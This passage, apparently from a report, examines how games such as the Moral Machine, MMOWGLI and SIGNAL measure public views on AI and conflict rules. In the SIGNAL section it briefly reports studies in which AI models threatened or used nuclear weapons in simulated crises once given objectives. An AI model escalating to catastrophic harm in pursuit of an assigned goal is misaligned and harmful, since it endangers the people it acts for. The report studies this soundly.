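| Naval aviation in 2030 | About 6,000 | Over 600 | 5,455 | About 9 | 35 |

LexLeader reports that the first piracy game drew 2,000 registrants and 800 active players, which look like rounded versions of Brutzman's 2,200 invited and 832 players. But 16,000 people had signed up by then, so about one in twenty of them played. Although these games were called "massively multiplayer", each had fewer than a thousand players.

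Each stage can also introduce selection error. People had to hear about a Navy game and want to join it, receive an invitation, and then find time to play. The Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Launches Online Wargame Focused on Countering Piracy* says the organisers wanted everyone in the Navy and anyone else interested to take part. That is a reasonable pool for ideas about piracy, but not a representative sample of the public.

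The averages also don't show how the cards were divided among players. If the most active tenth of players in the first game wrote half the cards, they would have written about 31 each, and everyone else between three and four. A theme that seems to run through the whole game could then come from a few dozen people. Any claim about what "players" thought needs at least a table showing what share of the cards the most active 1% and 10% wrote, which the organisers could easily add because they publish the cards online.

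### Forty-eight hours on poverty

The Institute for the Future's *Catalysts for Change* (2012) is a fuller account of a single game. The institute and the Rockefeller Foundation, a large American charity, ran the game on Foresight Engine over 48 hours in April 2012 to collect ideas for reducing poverty. The 1,616 people who registered came from 79 countries, and players wrote 18,207 cards, or about 380 an hour.

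Players could open with a "positive imagination" or a "critical imagination" card, and they chose the positive kind more than twice as often. Only about 18% of the replies were "antagonism" cards, which players used to disagree with an idea, so the invented licensing card, with 60% of its first-day replies opposed, is an extreme case. The low share of disagreement is hard to interpret because players may have liked one another's ideas, or those who disliked an idea may have ignored it, especially since the game's opening video urged them to be "a catalyst for change".

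The winner scored more than 88,416 points and the runner-up 66,156. The institute describes the winner as an experienced player who was "skilled in building followers". That skill is useful in a brainstorm because it gets people talking, but it makes the scores a worse measure of opinion, since the same sentence would score more from someone with a following than from a newcomer. The institute also suspected that some of the longest chains of cards resulted from players manipulating the game.

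Thirty-two game guides from 16 countries served as game masters. They marked 764 cards, about 4% of the total, as "Super Interesting", and could mark others as "Common Knowledge" or "Scenario Fail". The guides could easily mark a view that almost everyone shares as "Common Knowledge", while a pollster would report it as a main finding.

The institute's summary of themes is based partly on the guides' blog posts and partly on word counts. Community, education and work were the top themes, and the guides were surprised by how little players said about health. This does not show that poor people, or even the players, cared little about health. The game had asked everyone to think in terms of four "catalysts" (evidence, capacities, rules and stories) and gave awards to familiarise players with them, and staff then found that players had a lot to say about evidence and stories.

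A high word count can also reflect a few persistent players rather than a popular idea. "BasicIncome", written as one word, appeared more than 30 times in the cards, and an account called "basicincome" was the fifth-largest source of Twitter traffic about the game on its first day. The count would be the same whether many players independently thought of paying everyone a basic income or a few campaigners kept bringing it up.

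### Looking for outliers

The organisers did not design these games as opinion polls. Brutzman says in the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Researchers Challenge Citizen Scientists to "Change the Game"* that the aim was "surfacing innovative outlier strategies". The Institute for the Future's *Engaged Foresight in Action* puts more weight on getting people to think about the future than on collecting forecasts or unexpected ideas.

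Brutzman also roughly estimates that 80% of the results of the school's group wargames are common knowledge, 15% are unusual but unusable, and 1% to 3% are "golden nuggets" that might never have come up otherwise. At that rate, the 8,000 cards in the Singularity game would have contained between 80 and 240 nuggets. The scoring, the marks and the action plans all help the organisers filter out what the Navy already knew. Someone measuring public opinion would want to keep that common knowledge, because it is the closest thing in the game to a majority view.

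### What the storyline takes for granted

A scenario also settles some questions before anyone plays. In Superstruct, people who did nothing would die out. The challenge for the technology threat, quoted in Engadget's *Superthreats* (2008), was "How can we come together to secure our assets, both real and virtual?" Players could suggest almost any way of coming together, but those who thought existing banks and police forces would cope had no obvious way to take part. The plot also rewarded participation. After thousands of people had created profiles and more than 440 superstructures, the Institute for the Future's *Superstruct* update of October 2008 announced that humanity's expected collapse had moved from 2043 to 2048.

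The piracy game was similar. KUNC's *Navy Plans to Use Online Game to Fight Real Life Pirates* (2011) describes a scenario in which pirates were holding the world hostage, with Chinese and American warships nearby and relations between the two countries close to breaking point. Players then had to say what they would do. Organisers also shape the answers by leaving things out. Scientific American's *Navy Recruits Players for Online War Game to Tackle Energy Challenges* reports that, before the 2012 energy game, a Navy official said climate change would not be deliberately introduced, though players might bring it up.

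An AI game might begin: "It is 2031. An unlicensed AI model has shut down hospitals in three countries. What do you do?" This makes several reasonable answers awkward:

- "Do nothing yet" sounds callous, though a government might be right to wait for an investigation.
- "A licence would not have prevented this" disputes the story, and a game guide might mark it "Scenario Fail".
- "Existing law is enough" offers other players little to build on, so it would earn few points.

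The second stage is worse for all three. Bellonio shows an action plan from the Singularity game whose author had to explain how the idea would "change the status quo", which nobody can do for a proposal to keep things as they are.

Players still give awkward answers sometimes, because they write their own cards instead of choosing from fixed options. In Catalysts for Change, one wrote that "we often cause more problems trying to help certain people". Another asked whether some groups with little money but a sustainable way of life should be left alone. So the storyline doesn't prevent dissent, but it makes the amount of dissent a poor guide to how many people disagree.

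As with the briefing for a deliberative poll, organisers could measure the effect by writing two versions of the scenario and assigning players to them at random. Half would read about the hospital shutdown, and half about a slow licensing office that had delayed an AI system for detecting cancer. Everyone would then privately answer the same question about licences.

### What these games do well

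Players, like the members of a citizens' assembly, can raise points that a survey leaves out. In the piracy game, a player suggested public shaming as a deterrent, and a game master put that player in touch with someone already exploring the issue. A pollster listing naval tactics would probably have left that idea out. Players in an AI game could identify a risk, a loophole or a cheaper alternative to licensing that no official had considered.

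These games can also reach people in many countries. Catalysts for Change drew players from dozens of countries in two days, and playing was free. The platform was in English, but many people played in Spanish and volunteers translated their cards. In Ghana, a local research centre held sessions in person, and the organiser reported a full room and heated debate every time. Anonymity also helps players speak freely, especially in a navy, where a junior officer may hesitate to contradict an admiral. Players speak for themselves, without the assigned roles that complicate some other games.

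The institute's claim that a crowd can imagine futures that a team of experts would miss is harder to test. Superstruct's scenario included a respiratory disease spreading around the world in 2019, which now looks prescient, but the institute's staff wrote that part, not the players. The same scenario had red squirrels extinct by 2015, which did not happen. The institute admits that many cards in Catalysts for Change might seem naive or utopian, and calls the collection more "an agenda for innovation" than a set of innovations ready to use.

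### Has anyone run one on AI rules?

The 2017 Singularity game is the closest precedent. The Navy invited "people from all walks of life", and players came from at least four countries. Some of their ideas were about rules. One action plan proposed creating ethical AI, and Bellonio, in an analysis of the game, picked out laws for teams of humans and machines and switches to shut machines down. But the Navy's announcement was about how the Navy might benefit from the singularity, so players who thought that armed forces should stay away from such systems had to dispute the premise. The results are useful to a navy looking for ideas, but they are weak evidence of what rules the public wants.

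Nobody appears to have run a mass public game on AI rules in 2025 or 2026. The institute's list of public Foresight Engine games, which ends in 2018, includes none with AI in its title. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences tested a smaller game, a "megagame" on AI and ethics, at a festival in October 2024. Megagames bring many players together in one place to play in teams, and this one was designed for teaching.

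## The Moral Machine: how fixed choices shaped a global result

Players of the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars, could only click on one of two pictures, whereas MMOWGLI's players could write any idea that fitted on a card. The Moral Machine was probably the largest attempt yet to collect the public's preferences about a rule for AI. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. More than 2.3 million people took part, making about 17 decisions each on average.

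The Moral Machine's best-known result is that people want a self-driving car to spare the young rather than the old when it cannot save everyone. In a later experiment, most people preferred that the car ignore age, an option the game did not include.

### How the game worked

In each round, a self-driving car's brakes fail. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy riding in the car. The player clicks on the outcome they prefer. A session has 13 rounds.

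Each session had thirteen crashes: two for each of six differences between the groups (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status) and one that was completely random. In a crash that focused on age, the software matched the two groups on everything else, so a boy and a girl might face an elderly man and an elderly woman. In every crash, the software also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

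Awad and colleagues then used conjoint analysis, the technique that Lundgren and Tallberg later applied to made-up AI policies. They calculated the effect of age as:

effect = probability of sparing the younger group − probability of sparing the older group

The probability that players spared the younger group was 0.49 higher than the probability that they spared the older one. One group was always younger, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and players must have spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The effect of staying on course was only 0.06, which means players chose it about 53% of the time. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in one that included France and most of Latin America.

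The size of these effects depends partly on which crashes the designers included. Awad and colleagues explain that if half the crashes had set similar groups against each other, such as men against men, the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status would be about half as large, while those of swerving, being a passenger and crossing legally would be larger. The ranking of the nine factors, which Awad and colleagues offer to policymakers as a guide to what matters most, therefore depends partly on the mix of crashes.

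### Who played

About 70% of players were men, and most players were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. To check whether this mattered, Awad and colleagues took the American players who had filled in an optional survey and reweighted them to match census data. They divided people into 300 groups by age, gender, income and education, and gave more weight to players from groups that were underrepresented in the game. Twenty groups had no players, but these made up less than 4% of the population. Reweighting made little difference to any result except the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

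This check assumes that a 60-year-old woman who played the game has the same views as women of her age, income and education who did not. Awad and colleagues call that a strong assumption. They did not repeat the check for the other 129 countries they compared.

Having millions of players does not solve the problem. The standard error on the age effect is 0.0008, but this covers only random error. Suppose the correlation between playing the game and wanting to spare the young is 0.005, the size Meng estimated for reporting a vote for Trump. If 2.3 million of the world's roughly 5.5 billion adults play, Meng's formula gives an error of about 11 percentage points. The game would then be no more accurate than a random sample of about 17 people.

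Nobody knows the real correlation. Players spared the young about 75% of the time, so an 11-point error would not reverse that preference, but it could easily reverse the preference for staying on course.

Awad and colleagues also argue that the results deserve trust because they fit what researchers already know about different countries. Players in countries culturally closer to the United States made choices more like those of Americans, and players in more unequal countries treated rich and poor characters more unequally. This suggests that the game detected real differences between countries, but the figures for each country could still be wrong. If young, tech-minded men are more likely to play everywhere, they could push every country's result in the same direction. Awad and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat the data as the final word.

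### What changed when people could choose equality

None of these checks addresses the lack of an option to treat both groups equally. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that a game that always makes players sacrifice one group for another is bad at detecting a wish for equal treatment.

The main study began with about 3,000 people, in samples broadly representative of the United States and Britain in age, gender and ethnicity. After 647 were excluded for failing attention checks, 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons remained. Each person had been randomly assigned one of two questionnaires. In the first, 1,129 people had to choose, for example, whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. In the second, 1,223 people had a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally.

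Bigman and Gray report that the forced answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. When a third option let people treat both sides equally, most chose it. When they had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% preferred equal treatment when it was available. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equality was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. Because Bigman and Gray assigned the questionnaires at random, the extra option must have caused the difference.

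The two results on age can both be accurate. Suppose that 80% of people want cars to ignore age and the other 20% always want to save the young. If the game forces the 80% to choose, and they pick the younger group 68% of the time, it would record people sparing the young about 75% of the time overall. That matches the Moral Machine's actual figure and seems to support a rule favoring the young, which 80% of these people oppose.

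Bigman and Gray ran two further studies with Americans from an online panel. In one, 843 people could choose a blunter third option, that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted them to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

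In the other, 993 people chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only the situation, such as the number of people at risk, while the other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9%. But people could only accept or reject the personal features as a set, so someone who wanted to protect children without favouring executives over homeless people had to reject the second car. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people want cars to consider age alone.

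### The reply

Awad and colleagues published a reply alongside Bigman and Gray's article. They accepted that players could not state a preference for equality, but pointed out that anyone who thought age irrelevant could ignore it and decide on other grounds. If millions of players had done so, age would have had no effect.

They also objected to the wording. The first two options in the main study mentioned killing, while the third referred only to treating lives equally. That third policy could also be described as "indiscriminately" killing children and elderly people, which sounds much worse. With the blunter wording, support for equality was between 16 and 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. The two studies used different participants, so wording may not explain the whole drop.

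The reply's new evidence came from an optional page that followed the 13 crashes. The page had a slider for each of the nine factors, and players could put a slider in the middle to show that the factor should not matter. The reply reports the answers of 585,531 people.

| Difference between groups | Forced choices in the game | Bigman and Gray, with an equality option | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
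| Age | Strongly favoured the young | About 80% chose equality | Favoured the young |
| Gender | Weakly favoured women | 97.9% chose equality; 92.6% with blunter wording | Equality most common |
| Fitness | Weakly favoured the fit | 88.8% chose equality with blunter wording | Equality most common |
| Social status | Favoured high status | 84.7% chose equality with blunter wording | Equality most common |
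| Obeying the law | Favoured the lawful | 53.1% favoured the lawful with blunter wording | Favoured the lawful |
| Number of people | Strongly favoured more | Saving more most common | Favoured saving more |

The two sides therefore agree on much. In both sets of data, equality was the most common answer on gender, fitness and status when people could choose it. Awad and colleagues concede that the game may have revealed a bias towards high-status people that players would not want a car to act on.

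Their real disagreement is about age, and both sides' evidence has weaknesses. The slider users had chosen to play and then to answer more questions, and they had just made 13 choices with no option to treat both groups equally. Each slider also started at the software's estimate of the player's preference, not in the middle. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but only 190,862 moved the least-adjusted one. Awad and colleagues found similar results among users who did move each slider, but the starting point could still have influenced where they stopped.

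Bigman and Gray had a better sample and a randomised comparison, but their wording made equality sound attractive. A new experiment could randomly assign people to read a favourable, unfavourable or neutral description of the same policy. If most people still wanted cars to ignore age after being told that children would sometimes die as a result, the case for equality would be much stronger.

### The German rule against ranking victims

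Germany had already considered the same question without a game. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose members included lawyers, philosophers, car executives and a bishop, wrote 20 rules for the transport ministry. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between victims based on personal features such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. Under the same rule, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general "may be justifiable". Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property.

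The government wrote the ban on ranking victims into its bill on autonomous driving. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) prohibits a car's safety system from weighing lives by personal characteristics when the car cannot avoid endangering someone's life. The law took effect in July 2021.

The Moral Machine's players agreed with the German commission about animals but not about age. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need not follow the public, but that those who give children no special protection will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child. Bigman and Gray's results make that backlash less certain, since most of their participants would have supported the commission's rule. But neither study measured how people react to a real child's death,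 which may differ from how they answer a questionnaire.

A mismatch with public opinion would also not prove the rule wrong. The commission set out to protect individuals, and a ban on discrimination is most useful when a majority wants to discriminate.

### Is a choice in a crash an opinion about policy?

A player who spares a child judges a single crash, but a rule to spare children would apply to every crash. Cars would need software to estimate the age of everyone nearby, and it would sometimes be wrong. Someone could save the child every time in the game and still not want cars to carry such software. The game left this problem out because its scenarios involved no uncertainty about who everyone was or who would die, which Awad and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

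Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the game made players choose between Black and white people. The combined choices might reveal a racial bias, but nobody should conclude that the public wants racist cars. The slider results on social status suggest that this concern is not just hypothetical.

The best defence of forced choices is that some trade-offs are real. People who answer one question at a time can support every appealing principle, while the game shows which they put first when principles conflict. This is a good reason to make people choose between, say, saving more people and sparing those who crossed legally. It is a weaker reason to make them choose between men and women, because a car can be programmed to ignore gender, for instance by always staying in its lane. Equal treatment is a workable policy, so a game meant to inform policy should include it as an option.

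A more modest view is that these games help start a discussion. *How does the method change what we measure*, a 2019 comparison of virtual reality and text surveys, says such studies can reveal where people's intuitions conflict with regulations but are not meant as a blueprint for self-driving cars. On that view, the result on age was useful because it showed German officials that their rule might need explaining.

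### More realistic versions

In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023), Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues showed people eight crash dilemmas with a "no preference" option. They randomly varied whether participants saw the crash as a driver, a pedestrian or an observer, and whether participants had 15 seconds or unlimited time to answer. They report that changes such as time pressure and the "no preference" option led to different results from earlier surveys.

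However, "no preference" differs from Bigman and Gray's option of treating everyone equally. A person who firmly believes that cars should ignore age has a preference, so "no preference" would misdescribe their view. Adding a third option is therefore not enough if it isn't the one people want.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people could choose an emergency stop. They tended to prefer that the car stay in its lane and brake, whether or not this would produce the best outcome. The Moral Machine excluded that option by having the brakes fail, so its results could not show what may be many people's first choice.

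More recent work has moved away from life-and-death choices. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, asked people to judge ordinary driving situations that varied in the driver's character, whether the driver followed the rules and whether there was a collision. The final sample in the first study was 457 professional ethicists; 231 read descriptions and 226 watched computer-generated videos. A second study used more immersive simulations with members of the public.

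The driver's character strongly and consistently influenced people's judgements, while rules and collisions had less reliable effects. The Moral Machine's nine factors did not include character, so its results could not have shown this influence, however many people played. The format also changed how much weight people gave some features, though not always in the same direction. By contrast, an earlier study cited by Cecchini and colleagues found no significant difference between text, video and virtual reality when people had to decide who should die. Better options may therefore improve a game like the Moral Machine more than more realistic graphics would.

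### The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes

Newer interactive platforms cover AI more broadly. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents one where people share their hopes and fears about AI, then see which three "AI influencers" have the most similar views. Participants learn something about themselves as a reward for taking part, as they did with the Moral Machine, which showed players how their choices compared with other people's.

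Moreira and colleagues, however, paid for a sample of 330 Americans, matched to the population by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, rather than relying on people to find the platform and share it with friends. Matching on politics partly matches prior opinions, but participants may still have had atypical views on AI. Even a random sample of 330 would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

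Moreira and colleagues compared these people with 100 influencers chosen by Time magazine. The public feared AI getting out of control, while the influencers emphasised regulation. Some of this gap may come from the method, because the public answered on the platform, while the researchers took the influencers' views from magazine interviews. The researchers also suggest that influencers talk about regulation to distract from making money, but comparing stated views cannot establish a motive.

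The public's answers are also hard to turn into a rule. Two people who fear losing control of AI might disagree about whether to license large models, ban them or leave safety to the companies. The platform doesn't force people to pick an option they might reject, but this means they never choose between policies, as a government would have to.

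## SIGNAL: one question put to players and to survey respondents

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, compared a game with a survey by using both to ask whether countries would be more likely to use nuclear weapons if they also had "tailored" ones, which have a smaller explosion or a special effect. Tailored weapons roughly doubled the share of survey respondents who recommended nuclear use but made almost no difference in the game.

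### Three countries, five rounds

SIGNAL, short for Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands, is an online game in which three people each run an invented country for about an hour. Two of the countries, Green and Purple, have nuclear weapons, and Orange does not. In 209 of the 425 games, Green and Purple had only high-yield nuclear weapons, which permanently destroy six spaces on the map. In the other 216, chosen at random, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroys one space and an electromagnetic pulse weapon that disables whatever players have built on a space.

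In each round, players negotiate by chat, put tokens on the map to show where they might act, and lay cards face down. The back of a card shows whether it is nuclear, conventional or for construction, but not exactly what it does. Players then take turns using their cards. Some players agreed not to use nuclear weapons first, and some made alliances and broke them.

Players score points by building infrastructure, controlling resources and keeping their home territory. Scores are relative, so one player's gain is another's loss. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) explains that the designers chose the map and goals to encourage conflict without forcing it. Using a nuclear weapon cost about as much as using other weapons, and no rule penalised it, because the designers wanted players to develop their own norms.

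The 1,275 players included people from a Berkeley research laboratory and from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They were not a representative sample of any population.

The survey asked 208 people to advise the leader of a fictional country during a crisis. A rival planned a military base in a nearby country, then an unknown attacker launched a cyberattack, and a nuclear threat followed. In some versions of the survey, the country and its rival had only high-yield nuclear weapons, while in others they also had tailored ones. Respondents could recommend as many military, economic and diplomatic responses as they liked.

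### From log-odds to percentages

Reddie and Goldblum analysed both experiments with logistic regression, which reports results as log-odds. If *p* is the probability of nuclear use, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A probability of 75%, for example, means odds of 3 and log-odds of about 1.10. The basic model is:

log-odds of nuclear use = constant + coefficient × T

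Here T is 1 if tailored weapons are available and 0 if they are not. In the game, the constant was 0.981 and the coefficient 0.021. Without tailored weapons, the odds were e^0.981, or 2.67, and the probability was 2.67 / 3.67, or 72.7%. Adding the coefficient gives log-odds of 1.002 and a probability of 73.1%. The same steps turn the survey's constant of −0.722 and coefficient of 1.316 into percentages.

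| | Without tailored weapons | With tailored weapons | Difference | 95% range of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game: share of games with nuclear use | 72.7% | 73.1% | 0.4 points | −8 to +9 points |
| Survey: share of people recommending nuclear use | 32.7% | 64.4% | 32 points | 19 to 45 points |

Survey respondents with tailored weapons were twice as likely to use nuclear weapons as those without, and their odds of doing so were 3.7 times as high. Reddie and Goldblum describe them as about three times as likely, which overstates the difference.

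The game could have missed an increase of several percentage points, so it does not rule out an effect of tailored weapons. But an effect as large as the survey's, a coefficient of 1.316, would have raised nuclear use from 73% to 91% of games, which would have been hard to miss. Chance alone would produce such a large gap between the game and survey coefficients less than one time in a thousand.

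Readers could still draw either conclusion from this study, depending on which account they read. *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) says that the researchers' work with SIGNAL found "some support" for the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely. It does not mention that only the survey result was statistically significant. *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023), a presentation by other members of the project, reports no significant difference in the game.

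### Did the two methods count the same thing?

The 73% and the 33% are not directly comparable. The 73% is the share of games in which either nuclear-armed player used a nuclear weapon at any point, while the 33% is the share of individual survey respondents without tailored weapons who recommended nuclear use. If respondents had been paired at random, at least one person would have recommended nuclear use in about 55% of pairs without tailored weapons and 87% of pairs with them. Counting pairs therefore explains much of the gap in overall nuclear use, but not why tailored weapons mattered only in the survey.

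The study also reports results for individual players, but these add little. Without tailored weapons, about 36% of nuclear-armed players were the first in their game to use a nuclear weapon. That is half the 73% figure for whole games, because only one of the two armed players can be first, so it should not be read as matching the survey's 33%.

Another analysis is supposed to show whether each armed player used nuclear weapons at all. Its constant and coefficient are identical to those for whole games, and its log likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits, is twice as large. This would happen if the researchers had entered each game's result twice, once for each armed player. If so, the analysis does not independently confirm the first one, and the share of armed players who used nuclear weapons could be anywhere from 36%, if only one player used them in each game where they were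 used, to 73%, if both did.

The survey's way of counting may also exaggerate the effect of tailored weapons. Respondents who had them could choose from three nuclear options instead of one, so they had more chances to pick at least one. Reddie and Goldblum also looked at how highly people ranked the nuclear options among their recommendations:

| Nuclear option ranked | Without tailored weapons | With tailored weapons |
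|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 33% | 64% |
| In the top five | 30% | 52% |
| In the top three | 28% | 47% |
| First | 9% | 15% |

The difference in the last row is not statistically significant, and chance could explain why its coefficient, 0.652, is larger than the game's. A first choice is arguably the closest match to a move in the game, because players have limited money and cards and cannot do everything they might recommend. Much of the apparent conflict between the two methods may therefore come from how the survey counted recommendations. But only about 25 people ranked a nuclear option first, too few to show that the methods agree.

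### What players do when they know the end is coming

SIGNAL's players knew that the game would end after five rounds, so a player could launch a nuclear attack in the last round with little fear of retaliation. Letchford and colleagues expected this to affect play, but they needed a fixed length so that in-person games would finish on time.

Reddie and Goldblum repeated their analysis without the last round. In the remaining rounds, players used nuclear weapons in 61% of games without tailored weapons and 66% of games with them. The coefficient rose about tenfold, from 0.021 to 0.214, but was still not significant. In about one game in ten, players used nuclear weapons only in the last round.

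Leaving out the last round does not show how people would have played without a known end. A player in round three may already distrust a peace agreement because the other side will have a reason to break it in round five. Economists have studied this problem in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reviews experiments with a known last round and calls the evidence inconclusive on whether cooperation falls as players gain experience. It also finds that the game's parameters significantly affect how much people cooperate at first. Organisers therefore can't assume that a fixed end always has the same effect.

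A better test would randomly assign some games a fixed end and others an unpredictable one. The AI race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a virtual dice roll to decide when to stop, so players can't save a risky move for a known last round.

### Other explanations for the gap

The scoring may have removed the main reason tailored weapons would matter. Some scholars worry that leaders would find low-yield weapons easier to justify because they kill fewer civilians. But SIGNAL's players lost no points for killing civilians, so low-yield weapons didn't have this advantage in the game, and a high-yield weapon destroyed six times as much territory. Survey respondents, by contrast, may have been thinking about real cities. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a similar hypothesis from John Emery, that abstract,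 computer-assisted wargames encourage escalation because they hide the moral consequences of war.

Letchford and colleagues argue that a built-in penalty for using nuclear weapons would have biased players against them. That is true, but having no penalty also influences players, so setting the penalty at zero is no more neutral than setting it at any other level.

A small experiment with AI players also suggests that goals matter. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) reports that AI models often threatened nuclear strikes in a simulated war game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson found that their AI players avoided war until one side was given an explicit objective to resolve a border dispute on its own terms. The players then used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only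 a few times, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether goals or some other difference from earlier studies explains their results. The way AI models behave is also weak evidence of how people would behave.

Competition between players could also explain the gap. Unlike a survey respondent reading a written scenario, a player faces two people who can lie, threaten and hit back. Once both sides have nuclear weapons, fear of the other player may matter more than the type of weapon. Reinhardt and colleagues likewise suggest that having nuclear weapons may matter more than which kind.

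The players' characteristics offer some support for this. In the survey, the odds of recommending nuclear use were about a third as high for people aged 30 or over as for younger people, and almost twice as high for moderates and conservatives as for liberals. In the game, neither age nor politics clearly predicted who used nuclear weapons first, although women were less likely to do so than men. If a game makes people with different views behave alike, it may measure opinion poorly, though it may still be good for studying conflict.

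An hour of immersive bargaining might make people think harder about nuclear war, or it might make the weapons feel like game pieces. Letchford and colleagues saw some players use nuclear weapons at random, while others tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie. The scoring made a tie impossible, so the game could not reward the view these players seem to have been expressing about how countries should behave.

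Finally, the two groups may have differed. Reddie and Goldblum randomly varied the weapons within each experiment, but did not randomly assign people to the game or the survey. They also excluded games in which anyone left early, so their results describe only people who were willing to finish.

### The argument over wargames as evidence

Reddie and Goldblum say they would ideally have checked the game against real events, but there is no record of a war between two nuclear-armed countries using such weapons. They used the survey as a benchmark instead. An earlier presentation, *Experimental wargaming and quantitative analysis* (Lakkaraju and Reddie, 2019), calls the survey a "control set", but it differs from the game in too many ways to be a control in the usual sense. Neither method has been tested, so where their results disagree, neither can be used to show that the other is wrong.

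Supporters of wargames argue that games come closer to real decisions than surveys do. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, call this "ecological validity", meaning that people behave in the test much as they would in life. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, summarises their four reasons: games are more immersive, players interact with one another, players have to live with the consequences of their choices, and players can be experts who resemble real decision-makers. SIGNAL has the first three advantages, but most of its players were not senior officials.

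Tecott, who broadly admires their work, replies that a game can be more realistic than a survey and still not be realistic enough. No game can reproduce the stress of a decision that might kill millions of people, and results from one storyline may not apply to another. In many traditional wargames, referees decide what happens after each move and may push the story in the direction they want. SIGNAL avoids this by using fixed rules, though its designers still chose them.

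Goldblum and Reddie make a related criticism of games run only once, with no second version for comparison. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that when a game is played only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why players reach their decisions, so organisers need to discuss those decisions with them afterwards. They also mention anecdotal evidence that wargame data overstate people's willingness to use nuclear weapons.

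The veteran wargame designer Peter Perla puts less weight on strict scientific method. In an essay in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), Perla writes, "Games do not predict—people do." On this view, a single game can give someone a useful insight, which later events may prove right or wrong. But Perla warns against claiming "We proved that in the wargame."

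Downes-Martin and colleagues also warn about games that look valid but mislead the people who rely on them. They recommend an independent review of a game's assumptions and design, and advise against letting the sponsor play its own side or act as referee. This advice clearly applies to an AI company that sponsors a game about AI rules.

The results of some games can be checked against what actually happened. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2021) compared several ways of forecasting decisions in eight real conflicts. Students acting out the conflicts produced the most accurate forecasts, while game theorists and experts relying on their own judgement did no better than chance. This is good evidence that role-playing can help predict what people in a conflict will do, but it isn't evidence that the students agreed with the decisions they made in their roles.

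### What this means for games about AI rules

The SIGNAL study shows that a game and a survey may give different results, even when researchers set out to study the same question with both. It does not show the size or direction of any such difference for an AI rule.

In an AI game, a player's move could even be the opposite of their opinion. In the AI race experiment, players choose between SAFE and UNSAFE development. In one example round, the UNSAFE player earned 2.4 points and moved 1.5 steps, while the SAFE player earned 0.6 points and moved one step. A player who fears losing might choose UNSAFE every time and, for the same reason, want a law that forced everyone to choose SAFE. The researchers asked participants afterwards to explain their choices, but not whether they would support such a law.

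Assigned goals cause the same difficulty when players write the rules themselves. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a wargame in which experts set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon in a crisis between the United States and China. The president in the game had given them three ranked priorities, beginning with protecting American lives. Their rules were therefore advice on how to meet those priorities, and an expert who wanted to ban the weapon might still have written sensible rules for using it. Organisers of role-playing games about AI strategy, such as Intelligence Rising, also need to separate players' advice on meeting assigned goals from what the players themselves want.

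A randomised comparison of a survey and a game about AI rules could include a third group that plays the same game without points. Comparing the two versions of the game would show the effect of the scoring, and comparing the unscored version with the survey would show the effect of the rest of the format.

Such a test would need many games, because players in the same game influence one another. SIGNAL had 1,275 players but only 425 separate games. If scoring raised the share of three-player groups that adopted a licence from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 770 games and 2,300 players, not counting survey respondents, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 30 players in each game, they would need about 23,000 players.

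## Intelligence Rising: playing a role in an AI future

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, players act as real governments and companies instead of invented countries, as in SIGNAL. They can attempt almost anything, and a facilitator, rather than a fixed set of rules, decides what happens. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried the idea in 2017, and had tested it at more than 30 events by the time *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) described it.

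### Four teams and a facilitator

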